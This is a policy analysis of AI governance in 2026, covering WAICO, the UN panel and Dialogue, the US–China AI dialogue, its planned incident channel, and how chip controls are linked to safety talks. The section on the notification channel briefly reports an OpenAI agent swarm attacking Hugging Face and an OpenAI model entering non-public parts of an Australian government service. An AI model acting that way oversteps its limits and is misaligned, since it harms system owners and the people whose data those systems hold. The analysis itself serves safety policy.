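China has said since 2023 that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, yet WAICO is outside the UN. Guterres's attendance gave it some standing. In July 2025, the BRICS group of large emerging economies, which includes China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa, declared its opposition to fragmented and duplicated AI governance. China proposed WAICO later that month.

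Meanwhile, the UN was building its own institutions. In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 set the terms for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The following February, the Assembly approved the panel's 40 experts by a large majority over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chaired the panel, told the Security Council in September that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control".

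The experts published preliminary findings on AI's capabilities, risks and effects in July 2026. They promise in the report's summary (2026) to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism, and mention potential gains for health research and sustainable development. Governments discussed the findings that month at the first session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva.

| | WAICO | UN Global Dialogue | UN scientific panel |
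|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 38 signatory countries | Open to all UN members | 40 experts |
| Legal basis | A separate treaty | General Assembly resolution | General Assembly resolution |
| Work on safety | Common standards planned | Discussion of the panel's findings | Assessment of the evidence on risks |
| Work on access | Open-source AI, training, wider access to technology | Discussion of the gap between rich and poor countries | Assessment of AI's benefits and effects |
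| By November 2026 | Members still ratifying | One session held | Preliminary report published |

The UN bodies had done more on safety than WAICO by November 2026, because experts had at least gathered the evidence and governments had discussed it. The UN bodies also include or are open to the countries where companies build the strongest models. China is the only one of these countries in WAICO, so WAICO cannot set rules for frontier development in the United States.

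Neither the panel nor the Dialogue tests models, inspects laboratories or receives incident reports. WAICO may have an advantage in capacity building, since China has already promised training places, while the UN's proposed fund depends on voluntary contributions. Developing countries have good reasons to take part in both WAICO and the UN's efforts, and nothing in the public summaries rules this out.

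American policy also makes WAICO more attractive. The day before the Security Council meeting, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Governments that want a say in AI rules have more reason to consider WAICO if they hear that the United States will not negotiate those rules at the UN.

### WAICO and the five questions

In its main request, on capacity building, China asked governments to accept help more than to provide it. It wanted them to join its organisation and, as members, support its view of AI governance. At the conference that followed the signing, Xi complained about American restrictions on sharing technology, but the official summaries of the treaty contain no call for sanctions relief.

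The complaint came with no conditions. Ma had said that any willing government could join, and nobody has reported that members must oppose export controls or that China will withhold safety cooperation until the controls end. Pakistan's statement at the Security Council was more strongly worded, but it also set no terms for taking part in safety work.

The founding members signed the treaty and gave China a new organisation in Shanghai. The United States was not asked for anything and gave nothing. The parties agreed on safety only as a general aim. If the treaty's unpublicised articles include testing or incident sharing, WAICO would become the first case in which other countries made a specific safety commitment in return for China's offer of access.

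WAICO did not delay China's talks with the United States. The organisation was founded in July, after the two leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and before the dialogue's first session. China's legislature ratified the treaty on 6 November, less than two weeks before Xi received Trump in Shenzhen. Beijing did not make the talks conditional on Washington accepting WAICO.

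## The US–China AI dialogue of 2026

While China was gathering signatures for WAICO, it was reopening direct talks on AI with Washington, which had lapsed after one session in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and their economic negotiators held a first AI session in New York. The two governments agreed to keep talking and to set up a line for reporting serious AI incidents. According to the American account, the presidents also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions that use AI.

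Relations over AI technology worsened in the same months. American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again.

| Meeting | American account of AI | Chinese account of AI | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Not in the White House fact sheet; Bessent praised planned talks on "AI protocols" | A "constructive exchange" and a decision to start a government dialogue | The White House recorded promises on Chinese rare earths and nothing on American chips |
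| New York, 20 September | Dialogue established; alert system proposed | First AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism | Not among the points of agreement that China's Commerce Ministry listed |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | Looser chip controls reported as a main request of Xi's; not among China's eight listed outcomes |
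| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans to take part in major military decisions, according to Bessent | AI must always remain under human control | Tightened on 16 November; not in the Chinese readout |

### Beijing, May

Trump's visit to Beijing was the first by an American president since 2017. Afterwards, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would start a dialogue between their governments, according to aisafetychina, a newsletter on AI safety in China. Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment.

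The White House fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed access for American beef, but does not mention AI or American chip controls. After the Woodside summit in 2023, it was the Americans who wrote about AI risk.

The White House probably omitted the dialogue because it addressed the fact sheet to American workers, farmers and industry, for whom a dialogue about AI risk has no immediate benefit. The dialogue was also less settled than the Chinese announcement suggested. Lim and Kok report that the leaders discussed the idea in May without formalising it.

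According to the fact sheet, China was to address US concerns about shortages of rare earths and other minerals, and about Chinese export controls on the equipment and technology for processing them. Washington was asking Beijing for technology access, which is usually China's request to Washington. A day earlier, China's Commerce Ministry had published its own account, which described mutual tariff cuts that the two teams were still negotiating, according to Fortune (2026). The US trade representative later said that chip controls did not come up when the presidents discussed AI safety.

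The presidents also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade deals only with "non-sensitive goods", which presumably excludes advanced chips. Chinese officials who wanted to raise the chip controls formally would still need another forum.

### A summer of retaliation

The planned dialogue did not stop either government from acting against the other over the summer. On 22 June China barred exports of goods with possible military uses to ten American organisations, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. It also put 46 American companies on a government procurement blacklist. Beijing was responding to the Pentagon's decision to label Chinese technology companies as linked to the military, according to *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a report on the nationalist Chinese news site Guancha.

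The next day Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead of the United States, as Seth (2026) reported for the South China Morning Post in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. According to Guancha, he said China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was in the lead, so the United States had to keep that lead.

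Chinese officials have argued since 2023 that American restrictions hinder joint governance. Under Bessent's theory, the restrictions help persuade China to talk because they preserve the American lead that makes Beijing want to, and easing them would weaken that motive. The record gives this theory only limited support. China signed the Bletchley Declaration and attended the Geneva talks while it was behind, but it has never been an equal or a leader, so nobody has seen how it would behave in either position. In May, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry gave another reason for the dialogue, saying that two major AI countries ought to promote the technology's development and governance together.

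### The copying accusations

On 8 September three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American AI models. Lim and Kok name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba among the six. The agencies said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation "groundless".

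The method is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The American complaint is that the Chinese companies took the answers from other companies' models.

The accusation extended the dispute over technology access from hardware to model outputs. A developer who can learn from an American model's answers may need less of the computing power that Washington restricts. The accusation was also at odds with American licensing decisions, since the Commerce Department had licensed chip sales to Alibaba before other parts of the government accused the company in September of stealing from American laboratories.

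Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, had warned that a strategy presenting Chinese AI progress as the product of "illicit extraction" and loopholes would make technical dialogue on safety harder. He was responding, in a post that Domino Theory quotes, to an Anthropic policy memo that favoured tighter controls alongside deeper safety talks.

The events of September do not support his view in the short run, since the first AI session took place twelve days after the accusation. He may still be right about the quality of the talks. Officials who have just been accused of knowing that their companies were stealing have little reason to explain in detail how those companies test their models. George Chen of The Asia Group thinks distillation could come up at later meetings, once the two sides have built some trust.

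### New York, 20 September

Bessent and He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York a few days before Xi's state visit. Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed, that the next meeting might take place in two months, and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents.

The Chinese account was equally positive but gave even less detail. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during the consultations. Four days later, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong listed several points of agreement on trade, but on AI he said only that the first dialogue had taken place, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

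Much of the agenda seems to have come from the Americans. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on the American proposals beforehand, a source told Reuters. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said that China had not publicly set out a clear agenda or objectives, and that the United States had therefore shaped many of the proposed items.

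Beijing sent two signals before the session. Its cyberspace regulator publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks", a kind of danger that Americans recall Chinese delegates dismissing as academic in Geneva. A blog affiliated with state media criticized Anthropic and insisted that any limits on the most advanced AI should apply equally to Chinese and American models.

The second signal is also a form of linkage, but unlike the dispute over chips, it ties one country's restraint to the other's. Negotiators can meet such a demand within a safety agreement by making the commitments mutual, which would not satisfy a demand for chips.

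### A safety dialogue inside a trade mechanism

At AI talks in Geneva in 2024, a Chinese diplomat met officials from the White House and the State Department. In 2026 the two governments assigned the AI dialogue to the negotiators who handle tariffs and rare earths.

The new arrangement could tie safety to trade more tightly. The AI session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, so if Beijing called off a later round over tariffs, the AI meeting could be cancelled too, even if neither side had a complaint about AI. Bargains also become easier to propose when the same two negotiators can combine a tariff, a mineral licence and a chip rule with a promise about AI incidents. China's Commerce Ministry, which regularly demands an end to American restrictions, now speaks for the dialogue, though it was not on the published list of Chinese participants in Geneva.

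A simpler explanation is that the Bessent–He channel already existed. The two sides had met through it repeatedly since the spring of 2025 and had reached deals, so after two years without official talks on AI, they did not have to assemble new delegations. Bessent also describes himself as one of the key people responsible for American AI policy, so his office already handled both trade and AI.

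The governments' statements after the Washington summit fit the simpler explanation better. In the list of eight outcomes that Xinhua published, the trade results come fifth and the AI dialogue seventh, and the AI item does not mention the trade mechanism. The White House gave the dialogue its own name. By one account, the negotiators kept chip controls out of the September discussions.

Bessent would also have trouble trading away the chip rules, because they belong to Lutnick's Commerce Department, and Bessent had spoken publicly of differences between the two departments over them. According to AsiaOne, he played down the differences after Shenzhen, saying that all officials were committed to following Trump's instructions.

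MacCarthy and Schonander instead recommend regular meetings between technical specialists from the relevant agencies, who would share information and research without trading concessions. Any talks on export controls would proceed separately. The two governments have so far followed the advice on export controls more closely than the advice on specialists. Public accounts of the New York session name a treasury secretary and a vice-premier but no one who tests AI models.

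This evidence suggests that the two governments held the AI dialogue through a trade channel that already worked. The dialogue may therefore now depend on the trade teams continuing to meet, though not on China getting chips. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

### Washington, 23–25 September

On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI, would be a big topic with Xi, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said both countries had the ability and the duty to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control". Roytburg points out that the contrast let Beijing appear as the responsible party.

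The contrast was smaller in the negotiations, where the Americans had proposed the notification system four days earlier. Trump's remarks and Bessent's proposal are compatible if "guardrails" means rules that bind American companies, since a notification system between governments would not restrict those companies.

Roytburg also reported that loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests that week. Neither China's eight outcomes nor Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), a detailed account of the American fact sheet, includes any change to American export controls. The White House did record that the two countries were still working on American concerns about rare earth supplies.

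The fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese texts nearly agree on AI. Both describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology and a channel for incidents. They differ on the date and the name:

- The Americans wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and the Chinese that it would take place in November.
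- The White House said that the presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's list uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI, and so does the English version, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

The difference in name matters somewhat in practice. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so a channel for "SI incidents" could, read literally, cover nothing that exists today. The White House presumably means AI in general. But the Chinese government did not adopt the term in its own announcement, which is a reason for caution about American reports of what Xi has accepted.

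One outcome does resemble sanctions relief. The two sides extended the results of the previous year's Kuala Lumpur trade talks, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) gives the truce's new end date as 10 January 2027. Those results included the American suspension of the affiliates rule, so the Chinese subsidiaries covered by the rule presumably gained another two months of protection from it. China had eased its rare-earth controls in exchange for that concession, and neither government connected the extension to AI.

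The wording used to describe the relationship also changed, from "fairness and reciprocity" in a White House text in May to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity" in both governments' texts in September. Diao Daming of Renmin University told Chinese state radio that respect extends to each country's path of development and core interests, and that reciprocity means neither country may keep the rights while the other carries the obligations. A Chinese negotiator could use either idea to argue against the chip controls, as Fu Cong did in 2024 with the phrase about a fair business environment.

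The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon.

### The notification channel

In New York, Bessent proposed a system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. The channel the presidents agreed to that week is broader and vaguer. The American text describes a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and the Chinese text a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither description mentions national security.

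Bessent gave the fullest description of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. Either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel was still a plan, and Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported that Bessent hoped to build it with China.

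The public statements do not cover who would staff the channel, what counts as a serious incident or what either side should do after an alert. It is also unclear whether the governments would have to send alerts.

Two recent incidents show why these gaps matter. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. In June, during an internal exercise, another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics, although the company found no evidence that it had accessed individual patients' records. Both incidents involved American models, so Bessent's description could cover them. But neither target was Chinese, so an American official could reasonably conclude that there was nothing to report. A Chinese official might want to know about both, since similar agents could reach Chinese systems.

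Open models raise the opposite problem. If criminals download a Chinese model and use it to attack a hospital in Ohio, Beijing may learn of the attack later than Washington does.

Another difficulty is the absence of companies, which Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies identifies as a gap in the plan. Companies are usually the first to notice that a model has misbehaved, and a government can pass on only what its companies have told it.

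Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compares the plan with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. In his view, unless both sides agree on when to issue an alert and how to respond, one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. US–China hotlines also have a poor record. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

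Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's security centre, is more hopeful. He thinks the channel could become the first US–China mechanism for AI crises, and that the two countries need only accept that they share vulnerabilities, not trust each other first. With named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures, officials could establish facts and intentions early, when miscalculation is most dangerous. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

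The chip dispute did not prevent the agreement, but it could still affect how the two governments use the channel. A government that reports an accident with its own model admits a weakness. If Beijing expects Washington to use such a report to justify the next restriction, it has a reason to stay silent. American officials might worry that an alert would reveal to China what an unreleased model can do. A rule against using alerts as evidence in trade or sanctions decisions would help, though neither government has publicly proposed one.

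China readily accepted the American proposal because it was a specific version of what China had called for in its July 2025 Action Plan.

### The rule of 16 November

The dispute over access intensified again in October, when the United States banned Chinese AI products in federal civilian agencies and imposed new sanctions, and China demanded their withdrawal. At a dinner on 10 November, Bessent still expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the AI dialogue but warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the same dinner, the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, called for more cooperation in trade, science and technology.

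Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Officials had designed the original export controls for goods that cross borders. A Chinese developer could get round them by training models over the internet on chips in a third country's data centre, then bringing the models into China.

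Overseas computing had become more important to Chinese companies partly because Beijing was keeping most of their H200 chips out of the mainland. Bessent said after the summit that remote access "has been curtailed".

He also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. This argument goes beyond the military and human rights reasons that Washington first gave for the chip controls. If American officials come to regard the controls as a safety measure, trading chips for safety will make even less sense to them, since they would be giving up one form of protection to get another.

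### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, alongside the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He called the agreement very important and insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect it.

China's readout neither confirms nor contradicts him. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and make sure that it always remains under human control. This principle covers all AI, including military AI, but it does not indicate a new commitment, because Xi had used nearly the same words in Washington and they go back to the 2023 Initiative. The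 readout does not mention military decisions, the incident channel or the dialogue.

The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is therefore weaker than for the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, whose main sentence both governments published in identical words. Bessent's version could still be accurate. The Lima statement had already established the principle for nuclear weapons, and Xi could have agreed in conversation to extend it without wanting to publish the agreement. Beijing may also have been waiting for a formal text.

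If the presidents did agree, Bessent's wording leaves unclear how much they agreed to. He spoke first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The last version would let a commander start an operation and leave the choice of targets to machines. It would presumably also allow air defences that fire automatically, since using them is not a major operation. And a person can be "involved" by pressing a button after a few seconds' thought. At Lima the two countries' presidents had written of human "control", which is a stronger term.

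The phrase "minimum guardrails" has even less support. It appears in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary on a financial news site that does not give its source. The phrase is not in the Chinese readout or in Bessent's remarks as Reuters reported them, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. The summary also says the talks covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions, although American officials had said beforehand that there would be no announcement on the Board of Trade's work. The phrase may paraphrase an official's remark, but there is no good reason to treat it as agreed text. BigGo Finance also reports that, according to Trump, he and Xi showed strong interest in superintelligence but did not go into a specific definition.

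Xi was milder on export controls in the Chinese readout than he had been at Woodside or Lima. He asked the two sides to strengthen communication on trade and "address each other's concerns", which could include chips. He made no recorded complaint about American restrictions, though the Commerce Department had tightened them that Monday. Readouts are selective, and he may have been blunter in the room. As host of the regional summit, he had a reason to keep the public tone friendly. In the Chinese account, Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

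### The missing second session and the Miami summit

In September both governments promised another AI exchange by the end of November. As of 17 November they had not announced a date, and no public report of a separate session followed. The governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the second exchange. Yonhap had read the wording in the American fact sheet as a reference to that meeting, and Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue. Otherwise, officials probably met without publicity or postponed the session.

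If the presidents' conversation did count, the dialogue fell short of what Bessent had expected, which was for the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That work needs engineers and several days, and the presidents had only an hour, in which they also discussed trade, fentanyl, Taiwan and Iran. There is no sign in the public accounts that the exchange has begun.

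Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne, the tariff cuts and the future of the truce will probably be left to that meeting. The published plans include no AI item, but one could go in the action plan for the relationship that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up. The militaries' memorandum on crisis communication would also be a natural place for a rule on human involvement in military decisions.

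### The 2026 dialogue and the five questions

China asked for sanctions relief in 2026. Capacity building, its main theme at the UN and in WAICO, does not appear in the bilateral texts and was also absent in Geneva. Xi reportedly prioritized looser chip controls in September, and the Commerce Ministry demanded an end to restrictions on Chinese AI companies in October.

China's conduct gives no sign that these demands were conditions for taking part in the talks. Beijing held the first session twelve days after the copying accusations, accepted the incident channel when its request on chips had produced no visible result, and discussed AI in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department tightened the rules. It had four good occasions to leave the talks between June and November and took none. In that period it did use its leverage over rare earths in response to the Pentagon's labels,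 but it kept that dispute separate from the AI talks.

The United States granted no relief in return for cooperation on safety. It extended the trade truce in exchange for separate concessions, and otherwise added restrictions.

The outcome is the most the two governments have agreed on AI since Lima, but it is still mostly a framework. They have a dialogue that has met once, a channel that nobody has publicly put into operation, and an understanding on military AI that is publicly known only from one American official's description.

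China entered these agreements without first getting relief from American controls, so prior relief was not a condition. Beijing may still expect a concession later. Everything China accepted in 2026 demands little of it and is easy to abandon, so a government hoping for a concession on chips would lose little by agreeing to talk first. A stricter test would be a request with a real downside for China, such as reporting an accident at one of its leading laboratories while American controls on that laboratory's chips are still in force.

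## When linkage blocked cooperation and when it helped

China set a clear condition in only one of the seven cases, the 2025 trade talks, and AI safety was not under negotiation there.

| Case | What China asked for | Strength | What the other side gave | Result on safety | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative and Bletchley Park | Capacity building and sanctions relief | Demand, in a separate statement | Nothing on chips | China signed the Bletchley Declaration | US tightened chip rules two weeks before the signature |
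| Geneva and Lima, 2024 | Sanctions relief | Complaint in print; probably a demand in the room | Nothing on chips | None in Geneva; a sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima | US controls in force throughout, tightened after Lima |
| UN resolution, 2024 | Capacity building; sanctions relief in remarks to reporters | Demand | US co-sponsorship | Earlier principles repeated | Demand came after adoption |
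| Action Plan, 2025 | Mainly capacity building | Complaint in a speech | Nothing | Proposals only | Three days after the US promised stricter enforcement |
| Trade talks, 2025 | Sanctions relief and lower tariffs | Condition | Chip licences, a suspended Entity List rule, tariff cuts | None | Relief came before the AI dialogue |
| WAICO, 2026 | Capacity building | Complaint in a speech | 38 signatures; nothing asked of the US | A general aim | Founded before the first AI session |
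| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Sanctions relief | Demand | Nothing in return for safety | A dialogue, a planned incident channel and a reported understanding on military AI | US restrictions before and after |

### What varied between the cases

The strength of China's complaints did not determine whether it signed. It joined the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after demanding that Washington withdraw its new chip rules, and it accepted the incident channel in the week when Xi reportedly pressed for looser controls. The Star's *China voices ‘serious concern’ over new US curbs in trade talks* (2026) reports that He Lifeng also expressed "serious concern" to Bessent about new American curbs in a call before the September summit, while the two sides continued preparing economic results for the leaders.

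The nearest thing to a condition on AI safety talks was in the 30 August blog post that criticised Anthropic. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the account behind the post, Yuyuantantian, often signals official thinking. The post said that before any "substantive" talks, the United States must prove that its own AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Washington had published no such proof when the first session opened three weeks later. Beijing could say that the account does not speak for the government, or that the first session was not yet substantive. The condition concerned rules for American companies, not chips.

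Where China voiced its grievance depended on the forum. At the UN, it did so only in speeches and to reporters. Bilateral talks had no separate audience, so China complained in the meeting itself, which used up some of the time. This does not explain everything, because the 2025 Action Plan was mild even though it needed nobody's signature.

How much a safety measure demands of China may matter more than either. Everything China accepted required little of it, and it did not join the more demanding Seoul statement. One unexplained refusal is weak evidence, but it suggests that China's decisions depend more on what it would have to do than on what Washington has done to it.

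### A bargain in numbers

Suppose each government scores a deal by how much better or worse off it would be than with no deal, and signs only if the score is above zero. The scores below are invented.

| | United States | China | Who would sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First situation: safety deal alone | +3 | −1 | Only the US |
| First situation: chip access alone | −2 | +4 | Only China |
| First situation: both together | +1 | +3 | Both |
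| Second situation: safety deal alone | +3 | +1 | Both |
| Second situation: chip access alone | −5 | +4 | Only China |
| Second situation: both together | −2 | +5 | Only China |

In the first situation, the safety deal requires a concession from China, such as letting foreigners examine a laboratory. China would refuse the deal unless it also got chips, and the United States would not sell the chips without the deal. Combining the two leaves both governments better off, so linkage creates an agreement that would not otherwise exist.

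In the second situation, China gains a little from the safety deal alone, perhaps because it also wants warning of accidents. The chips are more advanced than in the first, and giving them up lowers the US payoff by 5. If China insists on the package, Washington refuses, and the two countries miss a safety deal that both would have signed without the chips.

But China's payoff is +1 if it signs the safety deal without getting chips and 0 if it walks away, so refusing makes sense only if it expects Washington to give in. A government in that position should complain about chips, see whether anyone offers them, and sign even if no one does. China did roughly this at Bletchley Park, in Lima and in September 2026.

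### Which cases resemble which bargain

The Bletchley Declaration, the Lima sentence and the incident channel resemble the second situation. China accepted them without concessions in return, so it presumably saw at least a little value in them, if only for its reputation. It could also have hoped for concessions later, in which case its acceptance would make the agreements look more valuable to China than they were.

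The US-sponsored UN resolution of March 2024 is closest to the first situation, with developing countries taking the place of China, and provisions on jobs, electricity and broadband taking the place of chips. If those countries would have accepted the resolution anyway, the provisions gained the United States only goodwill.

The 2025 trade talks followed the same pattern, with magnets in the place of safety.

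The Seoul statement may be a missed opportunity for the first situation. If China disliked the statement's specific commitments, a side payment might have persuaded it to join, but there is no public record of anyone offering one. Geneva fits neither situation because the delegations had no safety deal to accept or reject. The Action Plan and WAICO involved no bargain with Washington.

Nobody outside the two governments knows the real scores, and the governments may not know them either. Each has a reason to exaggerate what it gives up. A Chinese negotiator who admitted that the incident channel was worth +1 to Beijing would lose any chance of getting a concession in return for it. The United States has no single score for chips, because Bessent and Lutnick have disagreed about them.

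The scores also change over time. In the example China values chip access at +4, but by May 2026 Beijing was restricting imports of American chips. After that month's summit, Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) concluded that Beijing no longer treated looser controls as a top priority. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also saw less urgency. If chip access were worth only +0.5 to China, the package in the first situation would be worth −0.5 to it, and it would refuse. Roytburg's report that Xi pressed for looser controls in September suggests that China still valued some access, perhaps to memory or chipmaking tools.

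The American score for safety is also uncertain. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). An administration that dislikes rules may value a binding safety deal at much less than +3 and be reluctant to make concessions for one.

### How linkage could block cooperation

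The best-supported problem is that AI has to share a crowded agenda. In Geneva, the Chinese objections took up part of a seven-hour meeting, and no second meeting followed. In Shenzhen, the presidents had one hour to cover every issue. Ng reports that the new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, with a session of its farm working group to follow, whereas no public report of a second AI session appeared that month. George Chen of The Asia Group told her that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy to show results. When officials handle farm trade and AI in the same series of meetings, they are likely to settle farm trade first. This problem comes from discussing AI in the same channel as trade, so it would remain even if China stopped mentioning chips.

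Linkage may also lead governments to send the wrong people to talks. A government that expects to argue about export controls sends diplomats or trade officials, who cannot discuss how to test a model. American accounts of the Geneva talks fit this explanation. But vague planning can produce the same mismatch. Bloomberg reported that in July 2026 Chinese officials were still asking what the agenda was, partly so that they could decide whom to send. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) describes another cause, which affects both countries. The people who understand frontier AI mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to make policy and manage crises.

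A third danger is that China demands concessions Washington will not make. China has never held out for chips in a negotiation on AI safety, so this is untested. But it suspended nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan, which shows it is capable of holding out. Access to chips would also be harder for an American president to grant now. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists measures in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill that would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling, and press allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment. Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether the president could deliver what he promised.

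The last danger is that help meant to improve safety also makes the recipient's AI more powerful. Some safety work has this problem even without linkage. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) notes that working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. He suggests weighing how much each technique improves safety against how much it adds to capability. If a method made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Singer would not share the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

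Advanced chips do badly on Sheehan's test because they add a lot of capability and no safety by themselves. Seminars for officials from developing countries add almost no capability. Access to the strongest American models is a harder case. Chinese institutions could use Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws, to repair their own systems or to attack other people's. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, who think access might help Chinese defenders but would be politically impossible and should stay off the agenda. No exchange of testing methods has begun, so there is no evidence yet on how well the two governments could separate safety help from help with capability.

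### How linkage could make cooperation possible

Linkage might give China a reason to attend AI safety talks. In May 2026 McGuire wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing had long wanted an AI safety dialogue. If he is right about its motives, the hope of getting chips has helped bring Chinese officials to meetings where they also hear about risks. But Beijing also sent negotiators to New York in September 2026, when the agenda excluded chip controls, which Stanciuc calls the issue it has most consistently wanted to reopen. China evidently did not need chip controls on the agenda to attend, though it may have hoped to raise them later.

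The evidence that linkage helped is stronger for widening participation, which both the UN resolution of March 2024 and WAICO achieved. So far, participants have agreed only to general language. No one has tested whether capacity building can also win support for demanding commitments, such as a duty to report accidents.

Capacity building could also help safety directly by funding laboratories and training people to test AI systems. China proposed a similar step, mutual recognition of safety assessments, in its 2025 Action Plan, but nobody has built a platform for it.

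A Cold War case suggests that rivals can share safety technology. The United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites a history of earlier contact as an important reason this worked. The lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it. On this view, even an unproductive AI dialogue has some value, because the officials who attend will know whom to call when there is something worth sharing.

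### Paying for compliance: the ozone fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a good precedent for paying countries to comply with a safety agreement. It requires governments to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. China and India, which used few of these chemicals, stayed out at first because they expected to use many more as they grew richer, the substitutes cost more, and rich countries had caused most of the damage.

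In London in 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which industrialised countries pay for. It covers the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries, such as the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. The parties planned $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member eventually ratified the treaty.

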